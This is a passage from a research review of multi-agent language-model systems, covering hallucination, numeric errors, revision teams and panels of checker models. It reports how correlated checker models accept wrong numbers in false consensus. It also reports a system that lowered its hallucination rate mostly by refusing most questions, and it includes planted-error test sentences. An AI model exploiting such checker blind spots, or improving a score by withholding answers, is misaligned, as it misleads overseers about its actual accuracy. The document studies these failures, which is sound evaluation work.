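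In one case, a user asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. The agent looked up total income before tax instead of income from continuing operations. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the calculation would have given the same wrong answer, because the agent had chosen the wrong table.

In another case, the question was how significant the Resource Industries segment was to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. The agent divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. The expected method was to divide by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had found both denominators but chose the wrong one. Even so, 19.1% correctly answers a slightly different question, which shows how much such verdicts depend on the evaluator's definition.

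The percentages are less certain than they look. A single call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, classified each trajectory, and no human validated the labels. Each trajectory got only one category, based on the earliest cause of the wrong answer. Arithmetic comes late in the process, so a trajectory with a bad source and a bad sum would count only as a source error. The 1.1% is best read as the share of trajectories in which arithmetic was the first thing to go wrong. The evidence category is also broad, and some of its 145 cases may not involve a misattributed figure.

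### Where the two headings overlap

NumTrace is the stronger evidence because it scores individual figures and had an expert review. Both studies found that agents working from documents seldom miscopy or miscalculate figures. Most wrong figures are errors of meaning, in which the agent misunderstands what a number stands for. These errors belong under both numeric accuracy, because the figure is wrong for its purpose, and semantic grounding, because the source does not support the relation stated in the sentence.

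Binding errors can be counted as errors of meaning or as numeric errors, and the choice can create or hide a trade-off. Suppose that checking reduces unsupported facts in a set of answers from 10 to 6, increases binding errors from 10 to 14 and leaves two value errors in place. If binding errors count as numeric, errors of meaning fall from 10 to 6 while numeric errors rise from 12 to 16, which looks like a trade-off. If they count as errors of meaning, that total stays at 20 and numeric errors stay at 2, so no trade-off appears. Publishing separate counts of unsupported facts, binding errors and value errors solves this by letting readers group them either way.

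### Tasks where the value itself is wrong

The pattern changes when the agent has to read a number off a picture. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 100 charts from professional work, with 20 attempts at each. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, got 45.0% right in July 2026. Models often chose the correct curve but misread its height. One model, asked for the median height of a four-year-old girl, followed the correct line on a growth chart but answered 101.5 cm. The correct answer was 101.0 cm, and the acceptable range was 100 to 101 cm. When models reasoned for longer, they often kept the misreading and worked out its consequences instead of going back to the chart.

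Large numbers cause another kind of misreading. According to *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), models are poor at counting the digits in them. A missing digit makes a value ten times too small, even if the model understood the chart correctly.

Older models often made calculation errors in medicine. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, tested models on 940 clinical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function, and judged the formula, the patient data, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. GPT-4o scored 62.7% under the benchmark's original rule, which accepted any final answer within 5% of the correct one, but 43.6% when every step had to be right. The small model Llama 3.1 8B made 757 formula errors, 426 arithmetic errors and 301 errors in extracting patient data.

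Looking up the formulas and running the calculation as code cut that model's arithmetic errors to 74, but the model still made 237 extraction errors. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that a newer system also still made errors, 80 from extraction and 66 from the calculation tool that the model had written. In one case, the model did not infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Whether value or binding errors are more common thus depends on the task and the tools, so developers should measure both on their own material before choosing a checker.

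### A protocol for comparing designs

Every design should answer the same questions from the same documents and search results, and the same scorer should judge all the outputs. Comparing the designs question by question then cancels out differences in difficulty. For each design, a person should check a sample of both the outputs the scorer passed and those it failed.

The comparison also needs a single agent with the same token budget as the team. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.) Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and for which a stronger baseline was also available. That baseline combined several independent samples without discussion, and 53 of the 123 gains disappeared against it. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of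 the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five samples 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 is not an estimate for the whole field.

Counting calls underestimates how many tokens a debate uses, because agents have to read one another's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five agents debating for three rounds made 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples. Claiming that a team is better requires a baseline that used at least as many tokens as the team. A baseline that did equally well with no more tokens is enough to rule out an advantage. Free text is hard to put to a vote, so a suitable comparison is a set of independent drafts plus one further call that reads them all and writes the answer.

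Evaluators should run each design several times and report the average with an interval. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent only once, so their results do not show how much the scores vary between runs. The interval also has to account for the fact that related claims tend to go wrong together. Claude passed the binding check on 48.5% of the figures for group holdings, but those questions concerned only nine groups. Zhu and colleagues resampled whole groups to calculate the interval, which was 28.6% to 68.1%.

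Finally, the test should include planted errors of each kind, since natural errors may be too rare to show what a checker catches. For the retailer, whose revenue in 2024 was $200 million, a set of planted errors might look like this.

| Type | Sentence given to the checkers |
|---|---|
| Clean | Revenue rose to $230 million in 2025 because the company opened stores. |
| Unsupported fact | Revenue rose to $230 million in 2025 as shoppers moved online. |
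| Binding error | Revenue rose to $200 million in 2025 because the company opened stores. |
| Value error | Revenue rose to $320 million in 2025 because the company opened stores. |

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) shows how to do this with real accounts. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies, changed one figure at a time by between 0.5% and 20%, and excluded cases in which the altered figure did not appear in the text shown to the model. In nine of 14 complete test runs, the model reported errors in 95 to 100% of the unaltered statements, so its success at finding the planted errors did not show that it could tell altered statements from correct ones. The one model that raised no false alarms found every planted error in the exact figures, but only 79.0% of them after Panda rounded the figures as companies normally do.

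Planted errors should also vary in size and type. Guo and colleagues' checker caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the truth. Evaluators can plant a binding error by keeping the number and changing the name, as in an example from *JuryProbe* (2026) that attributes Bill Gates's date of birth to Steve Jobs. For each planted error, they should record whether the system corrected it, deleted the sentence or left it in place. They should also record how often the system deleted or damaged a clean sentence, because a system can avoid most numeric errors by deleting every doubtful figure, but it will then give few answers.

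## When agents that revise one another's text reduce hallucination

Agents that revise one another's text reduce hallucination with some models and increase it with others. The most careful evidence comes from the clinical study by Jang and colleagues, who split each written rationale into individual claims and checked each one. Of the four models they tested, only one produced measurably fewer unsupported claims when its agents worked together.

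### Four models on three clinical tasks

The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B. Each worked alone and in three kinds of team:

- In the panel described earlier, three specialists answered and a moderator merged their answers.
- In the debate, three agents exchanged answers over two rounds and an aggregator wrote the final one.
- In the hierarchy, three agents proposed answers, three more read all the proposals and wrote improved ones, and an aggregator merged those.

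All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The aggregator always had the original question and any source document.

The models did three tasks with 200 items each: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and looking for unsupported statements in discharge summaries. They gave a rationale for each answer. Jang and colleagues checked the exam rationales against a human-written explanation and, where that did not settle a claim, against 346,691 passages from medical reference works. They checked the other rationales against the patient's documents. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled the rationales. Two of the researchers also labelled samples by hand and agreed with each other on only 64 to 72% of them. Gemma's labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other. Single labels are therefore unreliable,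 but averages over 200 rationales are more informative.

The share of unsupported claims in the exam rationales shows the pattern for the best and worst of the four models.

| Model | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |

Across all models, teams and tasks, 12 of the 36 comparisons between a team and a single agent had a 95% interval for the change in hallucination that excluded zero. Four were decreases, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, spread over the other three models. If teamwork made no difference, about two of the 36 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so most of the 12 changes are probably real. But they are small compared with the differences between models. Llama's lowest hallucination rate in the table is almost twice GPT's highest.

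The task score rose in 23 of the 36 comparisons, slightly more than the 18 expected by chance. DeepSeek's best team got 89.5% of the exam questions right, compared with 87.5% for a single agent, a gain of four questions. Higher task scores did not consistently come with less hallucination in the rationale. The correlation between the two across each model's four set-ups ranged from −0.82 to +0.94.

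In DeepSeek's panel, the two kinds of unsupported claim changed in opposite directions. Claims that a reference refuted fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of the exam rationales, while claims that no reference could settle rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A developer who counted only refuted claims would call this an improvement. The rate of unsettled claims depends on how much the references cover, so some of those claims may be true.

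Adding agents made little difference. When Jang and colleagues increased the teams of GPT-5.4-mini and Llama from three agents to seven, only one of 12 changes in hallucination was distinguishable from zero.

### Replacing only the aggregator

Jang and colleagues tested which position in a team matters by saving the intermediate answers from the hierarchy and rerunning only the last call with a different model. The table gives the share of claims in the exam rationales that a reference refuted.

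| Earlier answers from | GPT aggregator | DeepSeek aggregator | Qwen aggregator | Llama aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing the Llama aggregator with GPT-5.4-mini, while keeping Llama's answers as input, reduced the rate from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini had about the same rate, 4.2%, when it worked alone. The aggregator had the original question, so it could have ignored Llama's answers and written its own. A developer who can afford GPT-5.4-mini as the aggregator should therefore first check whether the other six agents are needed.

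In the reverse swap, a Llama aggregator reading GPT's answers also had a low rate, 3.1%, because a weak model can pass on good text without repairing it. The rate was high only when both the earlier answers and the aggregator came from weaker models.

Which model is stronger also depends on the task. In the search for unsupported statements, 9.6% of the all-Qwen team's claims contradicted the source, compared with 12.3% of the all-GPT team's. Giving the Qwen team a GPT aggregator did not help, as the rate was then 10.2%.

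### Whether a model can repair its own text

In each of these teams, a model reads text written by copies of itself and produces a new version. Jang and colleagues therefore tested how well each model repairs its own text when told what is wrong. For each single-agent rationale with a flagged error, they gave the same model the item again, with a list of the flagged statements and the type of each error. For a refuted exam claim, the list included the passage that refuted it. The model did not see its old rationale.

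GPT-5.4-mini's rate of refuted claims fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, DeepSeek's from 5.6% to 3.8%, and Qwen's from 9.0% to 7.2%. Llama's fell from 14.0% to 12.6%, which was within the margin of error, and its other two common types of error rose slightly. When Llama had other errors to fix, it also introduced 0.16 new pairs of contradictory claims per answer, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other models.

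The next table compares this ability with the effect of teamwork. Both columns give the average change in the hallucination rate, in percentage points.

| Model | After seeing its errors | When working as a team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.3 | +1.7 |

The order is the same in both columns, which suggests that revision removes errors when the model reading the drafts can repair them, but otherwise each rewrite can introduce new ones. This would also explain why adding four more copies of Llama to the first three had so little effect, since the new copies are no better at repairing text.

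Jang and colleagues stress that they have not shown that repair ability is the cause. With four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. DeepSeek also made good use of the corrections, but its panel still added claims that no reference could confirm or refute. A team has to find its errors before it can repair them, and models are worse at finding errors than at fixing those pointed out to them.

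General ability might be a simpler explanation for both columns, and the data cannot rule it out. The four models also fall in the same order by how often they hallucinated on the exam questions as single agents (15.3%, 20.3%, about 23% and 29.7%). The repair test is also biased towards improvement, because only rationales with errors got a second attempt. Some of those would have improved by luck, while the clean ones had no chance to get worse. A control group that tried again without seeing the list would show how much of the gain came from the corrections. Llama failed to improve even with this bias in its favour, so the evidence that it can't repair its text is stronger than the evidence for how well the others can.

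### A cascade with fewer hallucinations and lower accuracy

Jamshidi and colleagues found a much larger fall in hallucination, with a small loss of accuracy. They ran 500 cascades on ten topics, such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, half with two agents and half with three. In the three-agent cascades, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent cascades, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, and accuracy barely changed (0.795 to 0.790).

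A text can contain fewer hallucinations and also be less accurate. To find out why, Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next agent's answer. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4% (for example, by making them less definite), and deleted 11.4%. They left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. Another 3.8% were true claims that the next agent distorted or removed for no good reason.

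An agent that suspects an error but can't locate it tends to cut or soften whatever looks doubtful. Suppose a draft contains ten claims, two of them unsupported, and the next agent deletes both of those and three supported ones. The hallucination rate falls from 20% to zero, but the reader loses three of the eight supported claims. The rate doesn't reflect this loss because it is calculated only from the claims that remain.

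The clinical study has the same limitation. Jang and colleagues measured what the systems stated but not what they omitted, and they point out that omitting a real finding carries its own clinical risk.

Deletion may not be the main reason the cascade lost accuracy, however, because the model changed at every step. LLaMA-3-70B's average hallucination score is identical, to six decimal places, to the final score of the three-agent cascades, and GPT-5.3's average is identical to the first agents' average. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 must therefore always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 combines the effect of revision with the effect of switching from GPT-5.3 to LLaMA.

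A smaller experiment with all six orders helps to separate them.

| Last of three agents | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 had a hallucination score of about 0.418 and an accuracy of 0.792 when it went first. When it went last, its hallucination score was roughly 0.33 and its accuracy was almost unchanged. Reading two earlier answers seems to have lowered the hallucination score with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more when another model wrote the final text, but this may only reflect how that model writes. Settling this would require results for LLaMA alone, which Jamshidi and colleagues do not report. Their single-agent baseline has the same figures as GPT-5.3.

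### What the hallucination score measures

The score of 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims were false. It is a weighted mixture of two estimates. The first compares each claim with a list of verified facts about the topic:

*r* = [(1 − *s*) + *λψ*] / (1 + *λ*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the embeddings of the claim and the closest verified fact, *ψ* is the claim's resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and *λ* is the weight given to that resemblance. For the second estimate, a language model reads the claim and the surrounding text and judges whether the claim is true.

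The weakness of the puzzle study's embedding comparison applies here too. A wrong digit hardly changes a sentence's embedding, so it would barely affect *r*. Embeddings are also insensitive to negation, which is why *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) adds a separate contradiction detector to its measure of how well agents' reasoning matches.

The formula can also penalise true statements. An accurate but unusual detail about the Roman Empire may have no counterpart among the verified facts, which makes *s* low and *r* high. If the next agent replaces the detail with a generic textbook sentence, the score improves even though the answer is less informative.

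The language model could catch a wrong figure, but its prompt contains only the claim and its context, so it can check the figure only against what it learned in training. That may work for the number of human chromosomes but not for a retailer's revenue. The weighting also makes wrong figures harder to catch, because the embedding estimate counts for more when the claims closely resemble the verified facts, as a sentence that is right except for one digit does. The cascade results are therefore reasonable evidence that revision brought the answers closer to standard statements about each topic, but very weak evidence about the accuracy of the numbers.

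Jamshidi and colleagues also tested a single model that could retrieve documents. Its hallucination score, 0.352, was higher than the cascade's, but its accuracy, 0.815, was the best of any method. Another table in the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same baseline, which still puts its accuracy above the cascade's. Retrieval gives the model facts it may not have had, whereas the agents in the cascade had only the question and one another's text.

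### Fewer errors through fewer answers

A system can also say less by refusing to answer. Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, describe a competition entry that answered questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. The system wrote one answer using retrieved documents and one without them. It then checked whether the two were consistent and rated its confidence in the answer that used retrieval. It replied "I don't know" unless the answers were consistent and its confidence was at least 0.9, or 1.0 if it had found no useful documents. The same vision model wrote the answers and did both checks.

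| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without checks | 27.88% | 62.50% | 9.62% |
| With the consistency check only | 4.81% | 0% | 95.19% |
| With both checks | 14.42% | 2.88% | 82.69% |

The hallucination rate, here the share of questions answered wrongly, fell from 62.50% to 2.88%. These percentages fit a test of 104 questions. If that was the number, the system without checks got 29 questions right and 65 wrong, and the full system got 15 right and 3 wrong and declined the other 86.

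The checks helped somewhat in separating right answers from wrong ones. The full system was right in 15 of the 18 cases where it answered (83%), compared with 31% without checks. If it had picked 18 questions at random to answer, it would have got five or six right. The system corrected no answers, however. Its accuracy rose because it withheld answers, including about half of the right ones.

The competition's rules encouraged refusals. A right answer earned one point, a refusal earned none, and a wrong answer lost one point. The system without checks scored −34.62% and the full system scored 11.54%. A system that refused every question would have scored zero, achieving three quarters of that improvement. Whether an 83% refusal rate is acceptable depends on the use. A company with staff to handle the remaining questions might accept it, but someone wearing smart glasses probably would not.

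### Discussion without rechecking

Some teams of agents show no clear gain. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that checked 40 research hypotheses against published papers. One agent argued for each claim, another argued against it, and a third decided its status. Each claim marked as supported had to come with a short passage from a paper. The hallucination rate was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% for a single critic on the same model, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.613).

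This null result does not rule out an effect of the design. With 38 and 34 usable runs, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 12. The test also compared two kinds of criticism with each other, so it does not show how either would do against an unchecked answer. There was very little revision to measure, since the system stopped after one round in 36 of the 40 runs. It could ask the user for clarification, but in the test it always received the reply that there was no further context.

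An audit of medical systems helps explain why discussion often fails to remove errors. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to examine the records of 14,400 cases from six multi-agent systems. False consensus means that all the agents accept the same wrong claim. In 16.63% of the cases, an agent reported something that was not in the patient's text or image. These errors usually appeared at the first reading and often remained.

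In one case, the first agent chose the right answer to a question about a pathology image, but described the label on the specimen as a surgical clamp. The other agents then reasoned as if the picture showed an operation, and all the agents, including the first, eventually agreed on a wrong answer. More discussion would hardly have helped, because they were relying on the mistaken description and none of them had gone back to the image.

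In 98.42% of the cases, at least one agent repeated an earlier view when it should have re-examined the evidence, though this is harmless if the view is right. The aggregator's errors in the final step are more worrying. In 28.76% of the cases, it accepted a claim because of the agent's title, such as "radiologist", without checking the claim. In 5.11%, it dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong majority.

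The audit's figures are approximate. When medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's verdicts, they found 48 false alarms and six missed failures. Zhu, Gu and colleagues did not count the same errors in single agents, which can misread an image just as easily. The audit therefore shows that discussion often leaves errors in place, but it does not show that discussion creates more of them.

Agents can appear to agree more while their reasoning becomes less similar. Wang and Yang compared the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer to a medical question. In one example, three agents recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how the drug works. On one of two question sets, contradictions between agents that agreed on an answer fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the compared steps after a round of debate, but the similarity of their reasoning also fell,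 from 0.801 to 0.769.

The fall in contradictions may be an artefact, because debate left about 14% of the questions without a majority answer and the analysis excluded them. If those questions were counted as fully contradictory, the improvement would disappear. The fall in similarity is more robust. Even if a debate does contain fewer contradictions, its claims are not necessarily better supported by evidence.

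### When to expect a gain

Revision works best when something outside the model shows where the error is. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in software engineering, in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Their agents turned written requirements into formal descriptions of an underwater vehicle's control system. One agent wrote each file, others checked and reworked it, and a repair agent tried to fix any file that still failed a final check. The researchers compared this system with a single agent over ten runs per model.

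A standard parser could check the syntax of one type of file. The share of valid files rose from 50% to 100% with DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% with Qwen3-max, whose single agent always left out a required line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already produced valid files every time.

The effect of teamwork on how well the content matched the requirements depended on the model, as it did in the clinical study. DeepSeek-V4 extracted the system's concepts more accurately as a team, raising its score from 0.90 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Qwen3-max showed no significant change on that task. On a related task, Claude's score fell from 0.92 to 0.86 because the agents that checked and reworked its files added things that did not belong there. Invalid syntax is easy to recognise and has an obvious repair, but an agent has to understand the requirements to recognise an invented concept.

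For facts, the closest equivalent to a parser is a source document that the reviser has to consult. Wang and Yang required each agent to name the medical fact or guideline behind each of its claims and say whether it agreed with specific claims by the other agents. With this format, the similarity of the agents' reasoning rose from 0.836 to 0.914 during debate instead of falling. Part of this rise may come from the shared format. Agents can also name the same wrong guideline, but a checker can look up any guideline they name.

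A developer can test the other condition, repair ability, before building a team. The test is to have the intended reviser correct a set of drafts with known errors, first with the errors marked and then with them unmarked. If the reviser can't fix marked errors, as Llama-3.2-3B could not, adding more agents of the same kind is likely to make the text worse. If it fixes marked errors but overlooks unmarked ones, it needs a source or an external checker to find them.

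If the reviser passes, the team still has to be compared with the same model working alone on an equal token budget. A team is easiest to justify when the reviser corrects errors well, the drafts contain errors it would not have made itself, and a source is available to settle disagreements. In the clinical study, where every team was made up of copies of one model, even GPT-5.4-mini reduced its unsupported claims on the exam questions by only one to two percentage points.

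## Why a panel of checkers accepts wrong numbers

Checkers that only accept or reject claims can't add errors to a text, but they can let errors through. Panels of these checkers accept many more wrong numbers than wrong names. Without a source to consult, each checker has to rely on memory and plausibility, and a wrong number often looks as plausible as the right one.

### Judging claims without a source

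*JuryProbe*, published in August 2026, provides the clearest comparison. Zhou and Lin built two test sets from true claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The first contains 300 true claims and 300 claims with an altered year, count or quantity. The second is the same size but has altered names instead. For example, one corrupted claim gives the release date of the film *Pacific Rim* as July 14, 2013, instead of July 12, and another replaces Bruce Springsteen with Elton John as a charity's person of the year.

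The panel consisted of three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each received only the claim, with instructions to consider any dates and numbers and answer "true" or "false".

| Altered part | Panel accepts if | True claims accepted | Corrupted claims accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At least two models agree | 58.1% | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Number | All three agree | 27.3% | 20.1% | 1.4 |
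| Name | At least two models agree | 63.9% | 11.9% | 5.4 |
| Name | All three agree | 39.4% | 3.5% | 11.3 |

The ratio is the panel's acceptance rate for true claims divided by its acceptance rate for corrupted ones. At a ratio of 1, the panel's approval would carry no information. Suppose 20 of the 100 numbers in a draft are wrong. By majority vote, the panel would accept about 46 of the 80 correct numbers and 9 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted numbers would be wrong. If the draft had 100 names instead, 20 of them wrong, about 4% of the accepted names would be wrong.

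For names, requiring all three models to agree doubles the ratio of true to corrupted claims accepted. For numbers, it cuts acceptance of both by about the same proportion, so a unanimous verdict is no better evidence than a majority verdict.

When the same three models received a trusted reference with each claim, their majority vote accepted every true claim and rejected every corrupted one in both sets.

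### Why names have the larger lift but the smaller danger

In a false consensus, every checker accepts the wrong number, so there is no dissent to warn of the error, as there can be with a majority verdict. Zhou and Lin use two statistics to describe how false consensus arises.

Each model's record has a 1 for every corrupted claim it accepted and a 0 for every one it rejected. The false-negative correlation is the correlation between two models' records, averaged over all pairs of models. If it is zero, knowing which errors one model misses doesn't help predict which errors another misses.

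The false-consensus lift compares the observed rate of false consensus with the rate expected from independent judges:

*L* = *q* / (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃)

Here *q* is the share of corrupted claims that all three models accept, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares that each model accepts on its own.

Zhou and Lin calculated the lift only on errors that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had rejected, so that very obscure facts would not account for the result. GPT-4o had a similar weakness, rejecting 286 of the 300 wrong names but only 214 of the 300 wrong numbers.

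| | Wrong numbers | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that GPT-4o rejected | 214 | 286 |
| False-negative correlation | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| Observed false consensus | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Rate expected from independent judges | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| False-consensus lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |

If the judges were independent, all of them would have accepted about 5% of the numeric errors (0.159 / 3.13 ≈ 0.05). Dependence between the models raises the rate by roughly 11 percentage points for numbers and 3 for names.

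The lift is larger for names than for numbers because it divides by the false-consensus rate expected if judges erred independently, which is only 0.17% for names. That rate corresponds to three judges who each miss about 12% of the wrong names, since 0.12³ is about 0.0017. For numbers, each judge would have to miss about 37%, and judges with that miss rate could not produce a lift much above 7 even if they missed exactly the same claims. In a third set of claims, with altered attributes, a single false consensus among 296 errors gave a lift of 54.55. A high lift is evidence that judges err together, but the false-consensus rate measures how many errors get through.

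A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separates the two influences. For two judges, the share of false claims that both accept is

*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With the approximate miss rates above and the measured correlations, a pair of judges would both accept about 23% of the wrong numbers and 6% of the wrong names. If the correlation for numbers fell to zero, they would still both accept about 14%. Completely independent judges of numbers would therefore be more dangerous than the correlated judges of names, because each of them misses so many errors.

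### Nine judges with about two votes

Adding judges helps less than one might expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task is similar to checking a claim against a source, as an agent does. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

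Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel's votes:

*n*ₑ = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ̄*]

A panel of *k* = 9 judges with an average error correlation *ρ̄* of 0.391 has 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6. For the three models in *JuryProbe*, the formula gives about 1.7 effective votes for both numbers and names. Effective votes measure how much the judges duplicate one another, but a panel's risk of error also depends on how often each judge is wrong.

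Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict could be a reasonable reading, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The usual remedies did little:

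- Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.
- Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective votes to 1.93. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini at the top.
- Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

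Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing model families. They tested 15 open models with two kinds of probe, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% despite a lower correlation. They recommend choosing checkers by their measured accuracy and shared errors, because model family is a poor predictor of both.

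A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Errors correlated more strongly within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34), so a new model family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, so developers have to compare a panel with its best member on their own material.

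### Why wrong digits get through

*JuryProbe* measures shared errors but does not test their causes. The most likely cause is that a sentence remains plausible when a digit changes. Three agents judging "Revenue rose to $320 million in 2025 because the company opened stores" without the retailer's report could not tell from the sentence that the correct figure is $230 million. A wrong name more often conflicts with something a model has learned about the person or place. This explanation is an inference, but it is supported by a control set in which Zhou and Lin used obviously wrong numbers and the individual models missed very few of them.

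Errors that models make on their own show the same pattern. In *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,193 errors in descriptions of molecules written by language models. GPT-4o was then given each molecule's structure and asked to identify the types of error in its description. Its F1 score, which combines how many errors it found with how many of its reports were right, was 51.0% overall, but only 12.7% for miscounted components and 7.9% for wrong position numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that models rely on surface cues instead of counting. Those two types were also among the three rarest, which tends to lower an F1 score, and counting atoms in a chemical formula is harder than comparing two dates.

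Shared gaps in knowledge are another probable cause. Models learn from overlapping text, in which the length of a baseball player's suspension appears less often than the player's name. If none of them has learned the number, they all have to guess, and a shared tendency to answer "true" will lead them to accept the same wrong number. Gorbett and colleagues observed this tendency in their models and consider it one reason for false agreement, along with ordinary inaccuracy and claims that are hard for every model. True-or-false verdicts add to the problem because any two models that are wrong must give the same answer, whereas models that calculate a figure can make different errors.

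Systems that compare texts as embeddings have a further weakness. "Market share grew by 2%" and "Market share grew by 20%" mean very different things but share almost all their words. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether embeddings from 13 models capture such differences. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's embedding than to the wrong one's.

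Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, the models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with values such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than guessing with four-digit integers. With percentages, the worst model scored 51.4% and the best 69.9%. A model with extra training on financial text was not clearly better than the version without it.

Surrounding words seem to make numbers harder to tell apart in embeddings. Deng and colleagues put every integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding, and sentences with neighbouring numbers had almost identical embeddings. Neighbouring numbers were easier to tell apart on their own. The test covered only invented sentences and comparisons of size, but the weakness appeared in every type of model tested.

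This finding matters for agreement tests like the one in the puzzle study, and for systems that use embeddings to search for evidence, which could easily rank a passage with the wrong amount as highly as one with the right amount. It does not directly explain the errors of the judges in *JuryProbe*, because they read the claims as text.

### Larger models, real errors and imperfect sources

The *JuryProbe* results are open to three objections: the judges were small, the errors were artificial, and the references were ideal. Zhou and Lin partly addressed each objection using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and the research abstracts that support or contradict them. Its false claims misstate a finding, for example by reversing a protein's effect on tumours, rather than changing one word or digit.

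Without references, the panel of small models accepted 40 of 190 false claims, 10 of them unanimously. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B accepted 44, and the number accepted unanimously roughly doubled to 21. The larger models were somewhat better judges overall because they also accepted more true claims, 139 of 190 compared with 113, but their errors were more strongly correlated. Zhou and Lin did not test this larger panel on altered numbers.

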